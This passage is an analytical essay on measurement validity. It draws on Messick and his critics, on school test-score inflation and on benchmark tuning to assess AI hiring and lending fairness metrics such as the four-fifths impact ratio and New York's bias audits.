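Messick's argument that outcomes bear on meaning is weaker for constructs that nobody has a theory of, because it relied on the nomological network of relations around a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues admit that researchers have no explicit network of this kind for AI constructs. Suppose a company replaces its analysts with a model that scored well on a reasoning benchmark, and the work gets worse. The benchmark may be a bad measure of reasoning, the work may need more than reasoning, or the company may have used the model badly. Without a theory, the outcome does not show which explanation is right. Psychologists have similar trouble with human abilities, so this is a difference of degree.

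A program also has none of a pupil's rights, such as the right to a fair chance to learn the material or to a second marking. Much of testing theory exists to protect the pupil. The program's maker does have interests, and these affect which errors come to light. A company whose product gets a wrongly low score can lose customers, so it has reason to complain, as a pupil with a wrongly low mark does. The company has no reason to complain about a wrongly high fairness score, and the people whom the program turns away may never see that score. Auditors who adopt Messick's rule, which he worded for low scores, therefore need to check high scores at least as carefully.

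An auditor can rerun the same applications through a program with a different cutoff and see whom it would have selected, whereas a college cannot place the same student twice. This makes software easier to test, but the auditor still doesn't learn what would have happened to the applicants afterwards.

The largest difference is that the construct an impact metric measures is itself an effect. If a city scores a program as fair to women and then finds that it wrongly flags them more often than men, the finding bears on whether the score described the program's behaviour accurately. Popham and Cizek could accept it as evidence of accuracy without changing their definitions. An auditor who classes it as consequential validity may treat it as an optional ethical question, when it is a basic check on whether the score was right.

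## How using a measure can change what its score means

Popham argues that nothing a school does with a reading score can change how accurate the score was. That is true of this year's score, but the school's response to it can affect the accuracy of next year's. If a low score leads teachers to concentrate on what the test covers, later scores may be a worse guide to how well their pupils read, even if the test stays the same. This looks like a problem for the narrow view, because a consequence of using scores changes what later scores mean.

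### Twenty topics out of a hundred

Suppose a subject has 100 topics and the state tests the same 20 every year. Pupils know 50 topics, 10 of them among the tested 20, so they score 50 percent. A parent who concludes that they know about half the subject is right. The test leaves out 80 topics, but the parent's conclusion holds as long as pupils know the tested topics about as well as the others.

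Then the state starts to penalise schools with low scores. Teachers notice which topics keep coming up, and spend more time on those and less on the rest. Pupils learn 6 more of the tested topics and 6 fewer of the untested ones. They now know 16 of the 20 tested topics and score 80 percent, but they still know only 50 of the 100 topics in the subject. Nobody has cheated and the marking is correct, yet anyone who takes the score as the share of the subject that pupils know overestimates that share by 30 points.

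Researchers call this score inflation, meaning that scores rise by more than pupils' knowledge does. It can happen even if pupils forget nothing. If they had learned the 6 extra topics and remembered all the others, they would know 56 topics, so 6 points of the 30-point rise would be real and 24 would be inflation.

In Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll. A pollster can infer the views of millions from a sample of a thousand, but not if a campaign finds out who is in the sample and visits only those people. Koretz thinks sampling a subject does little harm when stakes are low, but that high stakes give teachers a reason to neglect whatever the test omits. Matching the test to the curriculum doesn't prevent this, because a school can teach 20 suitable topics at the expense of 80 others. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005)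 therefore advised policymakers to use several measures, set attainable targets and give professional judgement a role again.

Two well-known maxims describe how using a measure can change what its score means. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is the claim that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure". Abigail Jacobs cites both in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* to explain why she thinks consequences belong to validity. She also cites "washback", the testing profession's word for the effect of a test on teaching.

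Campbell's law combines two claims, that using a measure to make decisions makes the number less accurate and that it makes the measured activity worse. In the example, the false 80 percent illustrates the first claim and the loss of 6 topics illustrates the second. Only the first claim is about what the score means.

### Score inflation in American schools

Scores on a test that teachers prepare pupils for cannot show whether the pupils have learned more of the subject. Researchers therefore give them a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* in a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test (called Test C in the study) until 1986, then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the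 researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents. The national median for the time of year was 3.7, meaning the seventh month of third grade.

| Year | Test | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, in its last year as the district's test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
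| 1990 | Test C, which the researchers gave again | 3.83 |

Scores fell by half a school year when the district changed from Test C to Test B, and had recovered by 1990. The recovery did not carry over to Test C, a similar test, on which the pupils of 1990 were four months behind those of 1986. Anyone who saw only the official results would have missed this gap and concluded that mathematics was back to its old level. The gap does not show that pupils knew less mathematics than before, because schools in 1986 were preparing pupils for Test C, which may have inflated that year's scores.

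The pupils might not have tried on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a different version of Test B a few weeks after the official one. This version didn't count either, yet the results were within one month or two percentile points of the official scores. Practice on the official test could have hidden some loss of effort, but a large loss would probably have shown. The researchers also compared the same pupils on both tests, and in mathematics the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

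In reading, the median pupil did about as well on the old test as on the new one. Official reading scores had hardly risen since 1987, so there was less of a gain for results on the old test to contradict.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the conclusion that high stakes caused the inflation. Its title refers to a fictional town where all the children are above average, and to the 1980s finding that almost every American state reported above-average scores. The article calls the evidence thin and objects that nobody can identify the district or the tests in the 1991 study. This secrecy is a real weakness, because other researchers cannot check the study. The article also argues that if stakes were the cause, inflation should be worse in grades closer to a high-stakes exam and in states that attach higher stakes to their tests.

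Kentucky's state test measured much the same skills as the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for individual schools. The state's published fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, while its scores on the national test slipped slightly. Koretz said in another Education Week (2008) article that parents want to know "whether your kids can read", not how well they do on the state test. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed the state's educators, who attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* compared Texas's gains from 1994 to 1998 with results on the national test and raised "serious questions" about those gains.

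Kentucky also shows how a second measure can mislead. Its average on the national reading test rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. But Lauress Wise found that the share of pupils left out of the average had risen from 3.9 to 8.9 percent. If those pupils were weak readers, leaving them out raised the average without anyone reading better.

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), the economist Brian Jacob followed individual Chicago pupils from year to year. From 1996–97 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils met national norms in reading. It also required third, sixth and eighth graders to meet minimum standards in reading and mathematics before they could move up. Both rules used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial test. Jacob predicted later scores from pupils' backgrounds, earlier marks and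 the trend before the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 in reading, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 62nd in mathematics and the 58th in reading.

Chicago's pupils also took a state test that had no part in the city's policy. They had been catching up with other poor Illinois districts on this test since before 1996. In third and sixth grade the policy made no visible difference to this trend, and after allowing for it Jacob estimated a slight negative effect. The state test had been the important one until about 1995, so teachers may have stopped preparing pupils for it, which would hide some real learning.

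Jacob then looked at which questions pupils had improved on. From the 1994 and 1996 cohorts to the 1998 cohort, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic mathematical skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points on more complex skills such as estimation and word problems. The Iowa test emphasized the basic skills heavily, and more than the state test did. This fits the 100-topic example, except that scores on the state test kept rising in absolute terms, so pupils may not have lost any skills in exchange.

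In reading, the gain was the same for all types of question but was larger for questions later in the test. Pupils improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth. The likely explanation is that they no longer gave up towards the end. This differs from score inflation, because a pupil who finishes the test probably gets a score that reflects her reading better than her earlier, lower score did. A school would still be wrong to attribute the whole rise to better reading.

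*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) matched 628 two-year changes in state test scores between 2009 and 2024 with changes on the national assessment for the same state, grade and subject. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more every two years than national scores. This gap is small, but if it recurred for a decade it would reach 0.25, nearly the size of the gains in Chicago. The paper does not attribute the gap to inflation alone. State tests may follow what the state's schools teach more closely than the national test does, and pupils may really have improved on that material. If so, the state scores are accurate and the two tests measure partly different constructs.

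### Tuning to a benchmark

AI developers have a similar incentive when customers or regulators look at benchmark scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that the usual inference from benchmark scores to performance on new examples assumes that the models are independent of the test data. Developers break this assumption by training a model on the test questions or, less obviously, by trying many versions on a public test and keeping the best one.

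Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a public test of 1,000 questions, some versions will score above 70 percent and others below it by chance. If these chance differences are independent across versions, the best of the 20 will typically score nearly 73 percent. The developer publishes that score, although that version is no better than the others and would be expected to score 70 percent on fresh questions. On a test of 100,000 questions, the best version would typically score only about 70.3 percent, so picking the best version inflates the score much less on a large test.

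Researchers competed on ImageNet's photographs for years, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set in 2019, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percent, which resembles the drop on the old test in the 1991 study. Newer and more accurate models lost less than older ones. If tuning to the original photographs had caused the drop, newer models should have lost at least as much, because their designers had had longer to learn from results on those photographs. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of photographs were gathered.

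Models also did much worse on two later datasets, LAIONet (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) and ImageNot (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2026), but their ranking again stayed stable. Salaudeen and Hardt trained six leading algorithms on ImageNot and found gains similar to those the algorithms had brought on ImageNet. Years of competition on ImageNet, a public test, therefore did not stop it from identifying better methods.

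Stable rankings alone are weak evidence against tuning, because if every developer tuned equally, every score would be too high and the order would not change. Audits often ask whether a system meets a fixed standard, so equally inflated scores would still let systems pass that should fail. One result on ImageNet suggests some adaptation to the test. About a fifth of its photographs could plausibly have several labels, such as a dog standing beside a street sign, but each has only one official label. When experts supplied all the suitable labels, the differences between models shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this as a sign that fine comparisons depend on the scoring method. Another possibility is that some of the later progress came from learning which label ImageNet's annotators tended to choose.

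### Which consequences affect what a score means

Score inflation is a validity problem even on the narrow view. By Popham's definition, it is invalid to infer from a score of 80 percent what share of the subject pupils know. Cizek could classify the gap between scores on two tests as evidence about what the scores mean. The exception is the causal definition of Borsboom and colleagues, by which the test would remain valid, though badly biased, because pupils who know more would still score higher.

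Messick's rule about flaws in the measure needs a small extension to cover score inflation. In the 100-topic example, the omission was harmless until the stakes rose, so using the test turned it into a flaw. Jacobs's feedback loop describes this change better than Messick's argument that outcomes can reveal a misreading.

Supporters of the narrow view can accept the feedback without counting consequences as part of validity. Direct sunlight makes a thermometer misread the air temperature, but nobody concludes that sunlight is part of accuracy. Pressure on teachers is likewise a cause of inaccuracy. The feedback gives these supporters another reason to accept, as Cizek does, that validation never finishes, because evidence from a trial in which nobody cared about the result may not hold after a state starts closing schools over it.

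The argument from feedback covers only consequences that alter what the score means, which leaves out many serious ones. In 1997 Chicago made roughly 20 percent of its third-graders repeat the year. If this harmed some of them, the harm did not make their scores less accurate. Holding pupils back did affect comparisons between years, because keeping weak pupils out of the next grade raises that grade's average, and Jacob had to allow for this in his sample.

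A school's average can also become misleading while every pupil's score stays accurate. The share of Chicago pupils in special education rose from 11.6 to 13.9 percent after the policy began, and the scores of many such pupils did not count towards the school's result. If a teacher moved a weak reader into special education to keep the average up, the average no longer described the whole school, which is a validity problem for the school's score. The harm to a child placed in the wrong class is a separate problem that correcting the average would not fix.

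The same is true of the 6 topics that pupils lost in the example. If the state noticed the inflation and reported the correct figure of 50 percent, the score would be accurate again, but pupils would still not know those topics.

Welner's *Consequential Validity and the Transformation of Tests* shows how much this can leave out. He cites a survey finding that 20 American states had made pupils' achievement a significant factor in judging teachers by 2012, up from four in 2009. He argues that such tests have become tools for changing what teachers do, and that the main question is then whether the policy achieves its goals. He imagines a state choosing between a technically poor test of complex, applied learning and a sound test of superficial learning. He would prefer the sound test for measuring pupils, but finds the poor one much more attractive for changing teaching, because teachers would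 prepare pupils for it with complex work. Feedback on score meaning gives no reason to prefer the poor test, but the use-centred view does if the state claims that the policy will improve teaching.

### Finding feedback in an audit metric

In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology), Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, recommends seeking independent confirmation of what pupils have achieved. A company that must publish a ratio of hiring rates, or the energy its chatbot uses per question, has as much reason as a school to target the number itself. The equivalent check for an audit metric is a second measure of the same construct, one the developer has not tried to improve.

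Suppose an auditor tests a hiring program on a public set of applications and finds that it wrongly rejects women 10 percentage points more often than men. On a second, secret set, the gap is 12 points. A year later, the vendor has cut the public gap to 2 points, but the secret one is still 11. The public gap shrank by 8 points and the secret one by only 1, so most of the improvement is specific to the public applications. The original 2-point difference between the sets is not evidence of tuning, since the secret applications may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs may have been. Auditors therefore need to compare how the two scores change, because one measurement on fresh data is not enough.

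Amsterdam's live pilot was close to a second measure, and the bias changed direction there. But the city had no secret set of old cases to show whether the reweighting or a difference in the applicants caused the change.

The second measure also has to be precise enough to detect a change. The national assessment tests only about 1,750 pupils per state, subject and grade. Reardon and colleagues put the reliability of its two-year changes since 2015 at 0.38, so well over half of the variation between states in those changes was noise. An auditor with a hundred applications from a small ethnic group would have similar trouble detecting a change.

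Any overlap between the two measures hides some of the inflation. In the 100-topic example, pupils would score about 61 percent on a second test that shared 10 of its 20 topics with the first, up from 50 before the teaching changed, and a researcher would mistake the rise for learning. But a second measure that shares nothing with the first may measure a different construct, which is why the gap between state and national tests is hard to interpret.

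The state could instead draw 20 new topics at random every year, so that teachers would gain nothing by guessing which ones to teach. Pupils who knew 50 of the 100 topics would score 50 percent on average, but their scores would typically vary by about 10 points either way, depending on which topics came up. That would make it harder for the state to tell whether they had improved since the year before. An auditor who replaces the whole test set every year faces the same trade-off.

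## Fairness scores: when a metric's label promises more than it measures

The best-known fairness score in American hiring is the impact ratio, an employer's selection rate for one group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and it invites 50 of the men and 30 of the women to an interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Anyone with the firm's records can check this number, but it is harder to tell from it whether the firm hires fairly.

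### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces the ban on discrimination at work, adopted with three other federal bodies. Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio as no such evidence. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. If a firm interviews two of four men and one of four women, the ratio is 0.5, but inviting one more woman would raise it to 1, so the low ratio is almost no evidence of adverse impact. If a large employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 800 people, so the agencies may still count it as adverse impact.

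Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to Californian guidance of 1972 and found no official reason for the 0.8 threshold. By one account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70 percent and people who wanted 90, and it suited officials who could not run statistical tests. The EEOC handled up to 80,000 investigations a year in the late 1970s, by one estimate, and needed a way to choose among them. In their notes, the agencies described the rule as "a practical means of keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies" on serious gaps, and said it was not a legal definition.

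Software developers later borrowed the name "disparate impact" from American law for a formula in popular fairness toolkits that only compares the ratio with 0.8. Under the legal doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that excludes one group more than another, whatever the employer intended. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. Watkins and Chen object that failing the toolkit formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal finding of disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and one federal court held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence.

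The rule may not survive much longer. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law might apply to AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), told the EEOC that its guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The office would let disparities count only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and would accept any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. But the opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases.

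The EEOC also plans to withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and leave other agencies free to apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The agency does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

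The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection is to a consequence of the metric. It argues that employers who fear lawsuits over disparities will make decisions by race until the numbers look acceptable. Its example is the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results rather than risk a disparate-impact suit. The court held that throwing them out was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The office is objecting to what the law does with a disparity, and its argument would hold even if every ratio were perfectly accurate.

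### Passing by levelling down

The firm with the ratio of 0.6 can reach the threshold in more than one way. It could invite 40 women instead of 30, for a ratio of 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, or it could keep inviting 30 women and cut the men from 50 to 37, for a ratio of 0.30 / 0.37 = 0.81. The second option, which philosophers call levelling down, takes interviews from 13 men without giving any more to women. American law forbids a firm to reject the 13 men for being men, but an auditor who receives only the ratio cannot tell which option the firm chose. New Haven came close to levelling down when it discarded the exam, since the successful candidates lost their promotions and the decision did not by itself promote anyone else.

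A firm that must fill a fixed number of places has less room to level down. With 80 interviews to give, it would need to invite at least 36 women and at most 44 men (0.36 / 0.44 = 0.82), so six interviews would go to women instead of men. Levelling down is mainly a risk at early stages, such as when a program decides whose applications a recruiter reads, because the number who pass can shrink without anyone noticing.

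The score of 0.81 is as accurate a measure of relative selection rates as 0.8, but it is poor evidence that the firm has become fairer to women, because their chances have not changed. The ratio does not reflect how high the two rates are, so a firm that invites 5 of 100 men and 4 of 100 women gets the same score as one that invites 50 and 40. If fair hiring means that women have a good chance of a job, this omission is construct underrepresentation.

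Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, report that AI researchers have no universally accepted definition of fairness. They divide the construct into the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors, which should make no difference to who receives it, and the morally decisive factors, which may. On their account, a system is fair if people with the same decisive factors face the same distribution of harm and benefit, whatever their arbitrary factors. In symbols, F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), where F is the distribution of the benefit b, d is the level of the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two groups.

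The impact ratio leaves out d. Suppose 60 of the men and 36 of the women are qualified, and the firm invites 50 of those men, 30 of those women, and nobody else. Five in six qualified applicants of either sex then get an interview. If qualification is the only decisive factor, the firm is fair by this definition, even though its ratio is 0.6. One could object that past discrimination explains why fewer women are qualified, so qualification should not settle the matter. The 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, address part of this dispute by excusing a disparity if the employer has validated the selection procedure.

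The definition does not rule out levelling down either. If the firm invited nobody, qualified men and women would have the same chance, zero, and the equation would hold. A strict egalitarian can call this policy fair but pointless. Someone who thinks fairness to women requires improving their prospects will not call it fair, and more data about the firm will not resolve the disagreement. This is why *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* treats whether a system is fair as a governance decision, even when it looks like a technical finding.

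On the unified view, the 13 lost interviews count against reading the ratio as a measure of fairness if the construct includes people's actual chances, because the harm then comes from what the ratio leaves out. On the narrow view, the claim that the firm has become fairer to women is inaccurate simply because no woman's chances improved. Anyone can tell from the formula alone that this can happen, before any harm occurs. Whether to enforce a threshold is a separate question.

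On the use-centred view, the regulator's claim matters. In 1978 the agencies claimed only that a low ratio shows them where to look. Levelling down weakens this claim only by hiding some employers from them. A regulator who says that enforcing the threshold will open jobs to women needs evidence that employers hire more women, which the ratio cannot provide.

### When approval does harm later

Using selection rates to measure fairness also assumes that selection is good for the person selected. This is reasonable for a job interview, but in Amsterdam the people selected were investigated. A loan can be good or bad for the borrower, depending on whether she repays it.

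*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models a lender that approves people by credit score. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score and defaulting lowers it. The paper compares a lender that only maximises profit with lenders that must also equalise approval rates, either across whole groups or only among the people in each group who would repay. After one round of lending, these requirements could raise the disadvantaged group's average score, but they could also lower it in cases where the profit-seeking lender would not have.

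Suppose, for example, that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. For borrowers with a 60 percent chance of repaying, the expected gain is 0.6 × 75 = 45 points and the expected loss is 0.4 × 150 = 60, so a loan lowers their scores by 15 points on average. Borrowers can expect to lose points if their chance of repaying is below two-thirds. Suppose also that the bank earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, so that it breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment. A bank that seeks only profit will not lend to anyone who can expect to lose points, but a bank that has to raise its approval rate for one group might make such loans.

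Suppose the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants from a rich district. A poor district also has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90 percent chance of repaying, 20 have a 70 percent chance and 60 have a 60 percent chance. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Approved in the poor district | Impact ratio | Expected change in the district's credit scores, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (profit only) | 0.33 | +1,050 points |
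| 40 | 0.67 | +1,200 points |
| 48 | 0.80 | +1,080 points |
| 60 | 1.00 | +900 points |

The ratio of approval rates improves with every extra loan to the district, but the district does best when the ratio is 0.67. Equal approval rates leave it worse off than it would be if the bank cared only about profit. The best policy for these borrowers would fail the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to lending. Watkins and Chen note that the US fair-lending regulations do not mention the rule.

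These results depend on the bank's estimates being right. If applicants to whom the bank gives a 60 percent chance of repaying actually repay 80 percent of the time, they gain 30 points on average, and equal approval rates become the best policy in the table. Liu and colleagues also found that measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness requirements help. A credit score also captures only part of what a loan does for somebody who needs a car to get to work. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later simulated lending over many rounds and concluded that looking at a single round gives an incomplete picture of the long-term effects. These models show that such harm is possible, but they don't measure how often banks cause it.

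The harm could be the fault of the metric or of the decision to enforce it. The ratio accurately measures who got loans, but it misleads people who assume a loan is a benefit, because it counts a loan that damages someone's credit the same as one that improves it. An auditor could correct this by comparing expected gains instead of approvals. But if the bank knew the loans would harm the weakest borrowers and made them anyway to equalise the ratio, the fault was in its decision rather than in the metric.

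This is a better case for Messick than levelling down, because approval records don't show whether the last 20 borrowers gained or lost, so somebody has to find out what happened to them. Supporters of the narrow view can accept the defaults as evidence that approval is a poor measure of benefit, as Cizek did with the golf-ball packers, and still treat enforcement as a separate question. On the use-centred view, a regulator who imposes equal approval rates to help the poor district has made a claim that the fall from +1,050 to +900 contradicts. If the regulator instead says that people are entitled to equal access to credit, whatever it does to their scores, the fall doesn't contradict that claim, and critics need a moral argument more than repayment data.

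### New York's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools used in hiring and promotion. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. Employers must publish the impact ratios, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

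Few employers have posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search for reports from 391 employers, and the students found 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have a good deal of discretion in deciding whether it covers their software. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. In December 2025 the state comptroller's office criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

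Unpublished audits can make the published ratios misleading as a set, even if each ratio is correct. Suppose that 100 employers use such tools, and that half have ratios above 0.8 and half below. If 20 employers with good ratios post their audits and only 2 of the others do, 91 percent of the posted audits are above the threshold, compared with 50 percent of all the tools. Kentucky's reading average could mislead in much the same way when schools left more pupils out of it. The real reports are consistent with selective publication, but also with a city where most tools have good ratios and most employers do not use tools that the law covers.

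*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) summarises a study of a commercial hiring platform by researchers affiliated with it, covering about 400,000 candidates and 60 models built for 26 employers. The overall ratio was 0.93 for Black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates, both compared with white candidates, and 0.98 for women compared with men. These figures may well be right, but some of the 60 models could still have a ratio below 0.8, and an applicant for a particular job is assessed by only one of them.

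Even a complete set of ratios would not show whether a rejected woman lost the interview because of bias. If a program rejects five women because of their sex and accepts five others because of theirs, the ratio is the same as if it had done neither. Barach proposes testing each decision separately. His program replaces an applicant's sex, race and closely related details with those of the favoured group, scores the application again, and checks whether the decision changes. He tried it on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as success. Reviewing 5 percent of the decisions found 55 percent of the harmed people, compared with 6 percent when reviewers chose cases by group. The comparison favours his method, because he counted people as harmed if the same replacement changed their result. But he is right that the phrase "bias audit" suggests that individuals can find out whether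 they were harmed, which a ratio does not show.

On the narrow view, every posted ratio can be accurate, and the mistake is to generalise from them to the whole city. Messick's rule gives a similar answer. If a biased tool keeps rejecting people because the employer using it never published an audit, the policy failed, and the ratio did not cause the harm.

The use-centred view requires more evidence, because the city presents the audits as a protection for applicants. Supporting that claim would take evidence that employers with low ratios change their tools or stop using them, and a handful of mostly favourable reports provides almost none. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability requires someone who can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. By that standard, posting the ratios is at most a first step toward accountability.

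### Unbiased because incompetent

An impact ratio can also look good because the tool cannot tell applicants apart. Webster tested this in 2025 on the free versions of eight AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They were consumer products, not dedicated hiring systems, and newer models have since replaced them. He wrote a strong fictitious résumé for a finance director's job, a reasonable one for a human resources manager's job, and a weak one for a senior post in fraud prevention. He gave the chatbots each résumé under 18 names that suggested Black, Hispanic or white men or women, and also with the name removed, and asked them to act as an experienced recruiter and rate the candidate from 1 to 100.

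The fast version of Grok looked close to neutral. It gave the finance and HR résumés the same average rating for every group as it gave them without a name, and on the weak résumé, named candidates lost between 0.6 and 4.8 points. Webster then submitted the nameless résumés for the wrong jobs. For the HR post, Grok gave the HR manager 92, the fraud candidate 92 and the finance manager 89. Whether the résumé matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok's ratings. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same candidates 83, 61 and 24, and the match explained 79 percent of the variation.

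ChatGPT's result shows that a chatbot can be both competent and nearly neutral. On the two better résumés, its average rating for every group was within 1.6 points of its rating for the nameless version. On the weak résumé, it rated every group 3 to 5 points lower than the nameless version.

The fast version of Gemini rated the weak résumé 8 points lower with white women's names than with no name, and 24 points lower with Hispanic women's names. Every group lost points, so comparing the groups only with each other would understate how much having a name lowered the scores. The impact ratio has the same limitation because it also compares groups only with each other.

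If an employer invited everyone whom Grok rated above 80, all three people would get an interview for the HR job, and the impact ratio would be 1. A lottery would also give every group the same chance, though it ignores qualifications. The definition by Truong and colleagues would not expose a tool that does the same, because it requires equal prospects for equally qualified people of different groups but not better prospects for better-qualified people. An employer who relied on such a tool would reject good applicants from every group at the same rate. This is an effect of the system, and it becomes a consequence of the metric only if the employer uses or keeps the tool because of the good ratio.

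The American guidelines make that more likely. If the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect the employer to validate its parts. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes that under the Civil Rights Act the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Enforcement agencies usually reach that question only after a ratio has failed, so a tool that measures nothing may never be checked. Webster proposes that auditors always check both bias and competence.

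Fairness scores can also be wrong. Scores that compare errors between groups depend on a correct record of who deserved selection, and that record may contain the prejudice the auditor is looking for. Webster describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Some classifiers looked unbiased by the usual metrics but had a 10 percent disparity once the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data. On all three views, this is a fault in the measurement, regardless of its consequences.

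The three views also nearly agree about the incompetent chatbot. Popham could say that the ratio supports the inference that the tool treats men and women alike, but not that it judges them fairly, because it hardly judges them. Messick would add that the word "fair" leads employers to expect competent judgement from a score that doesn't measure it. Kane and Shepard would require evidence for what the vendor claims, so a vendor who promises the best candidates without bias would need evidence of both quality and lack of bias, while one who promises only equal selection rates would not.

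Where the 1978 guidelines require validation, they also warn that evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not be good enough to justify ranking applicants. By that standard, a chatbot that can only screen out clearly weak applications should not be used to rank the rest.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The disagreement is partly about what people conclude when they hear that a hiring tool has passed a bias audit. Shepard believes people take "valid" to mean adequate for its purpose, and Jacobs fears that the label "fair" hides unfair outcomes, but neither has tested this. Researchers could show employers and job applicants the same ratio and ask them whether the tool picks good candidates, whether more women now get jobs, and whether a particular rejection was fair. Truong and colleagues cite work in which members of the public interpreted the same fairness metric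 differently depending on the explanation they received. The narrow use of "valid" does little harm if most people read the ratio only as a comparison of selection rates. But if most take it as proof that the tool chooses well, an accurate ratio can mislead them, and auditors who call it valid make this worse.

Regulators could also learn how employers raise their ratios if they collected each ratio together with the number of applicants and people selected in each group, before and after the change. For the firm in the example, these figures would show whether it had invited ten more women or thirteen fewer men. To find out how far the posted audits in New York misrepresent employers' results, the city would have to compare them with the unpublished ones or with its own auditors' tests of a random sample of employers. None of this is possible unless employers record applicants' race and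 sex. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that some state laws may still require such records, whatever happens to the federal rules.

Cizek and Messick disagree about how often outcomes expose a fault in what a score means, and researchers could count how often this happens. For a large sample of audited hiring and lending tools, one team would look for flaws using only the formulas, the data and tests like Webster's, and another would follow what happened to the people affected. If Cizek is right, the second team will seldom find a measurement flaw that the first one missed. In the cases here, arithmetic was enough to reveal levelling down, and three mismatched résumés were enough to reveal the incompetent chatbot. Only in the lending case was it necessary to follow people afterwards, and the evidence there comes from a model.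 A count based on real borrowers would have to include some whom the bank would normally refuse, just as the college could test its placement rule only by making exceptions to it.

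## Environmental footprints: when the measured quantity is physical

Energy, unlike fairness, can be measured with a meter, and the reading is right or wrong whatever people do with it. That makes meter readings an easy case for the narrow view. A chatbot's carbon footprint is a harder case because it can't be read off a meter. Someone has to decide which machines to count, how to divide their energy among users, and which power stations' emissions to assign to the electricity.

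### From a meter reading to grams of carbon

The usual formula for one request to an AI system has two parts:

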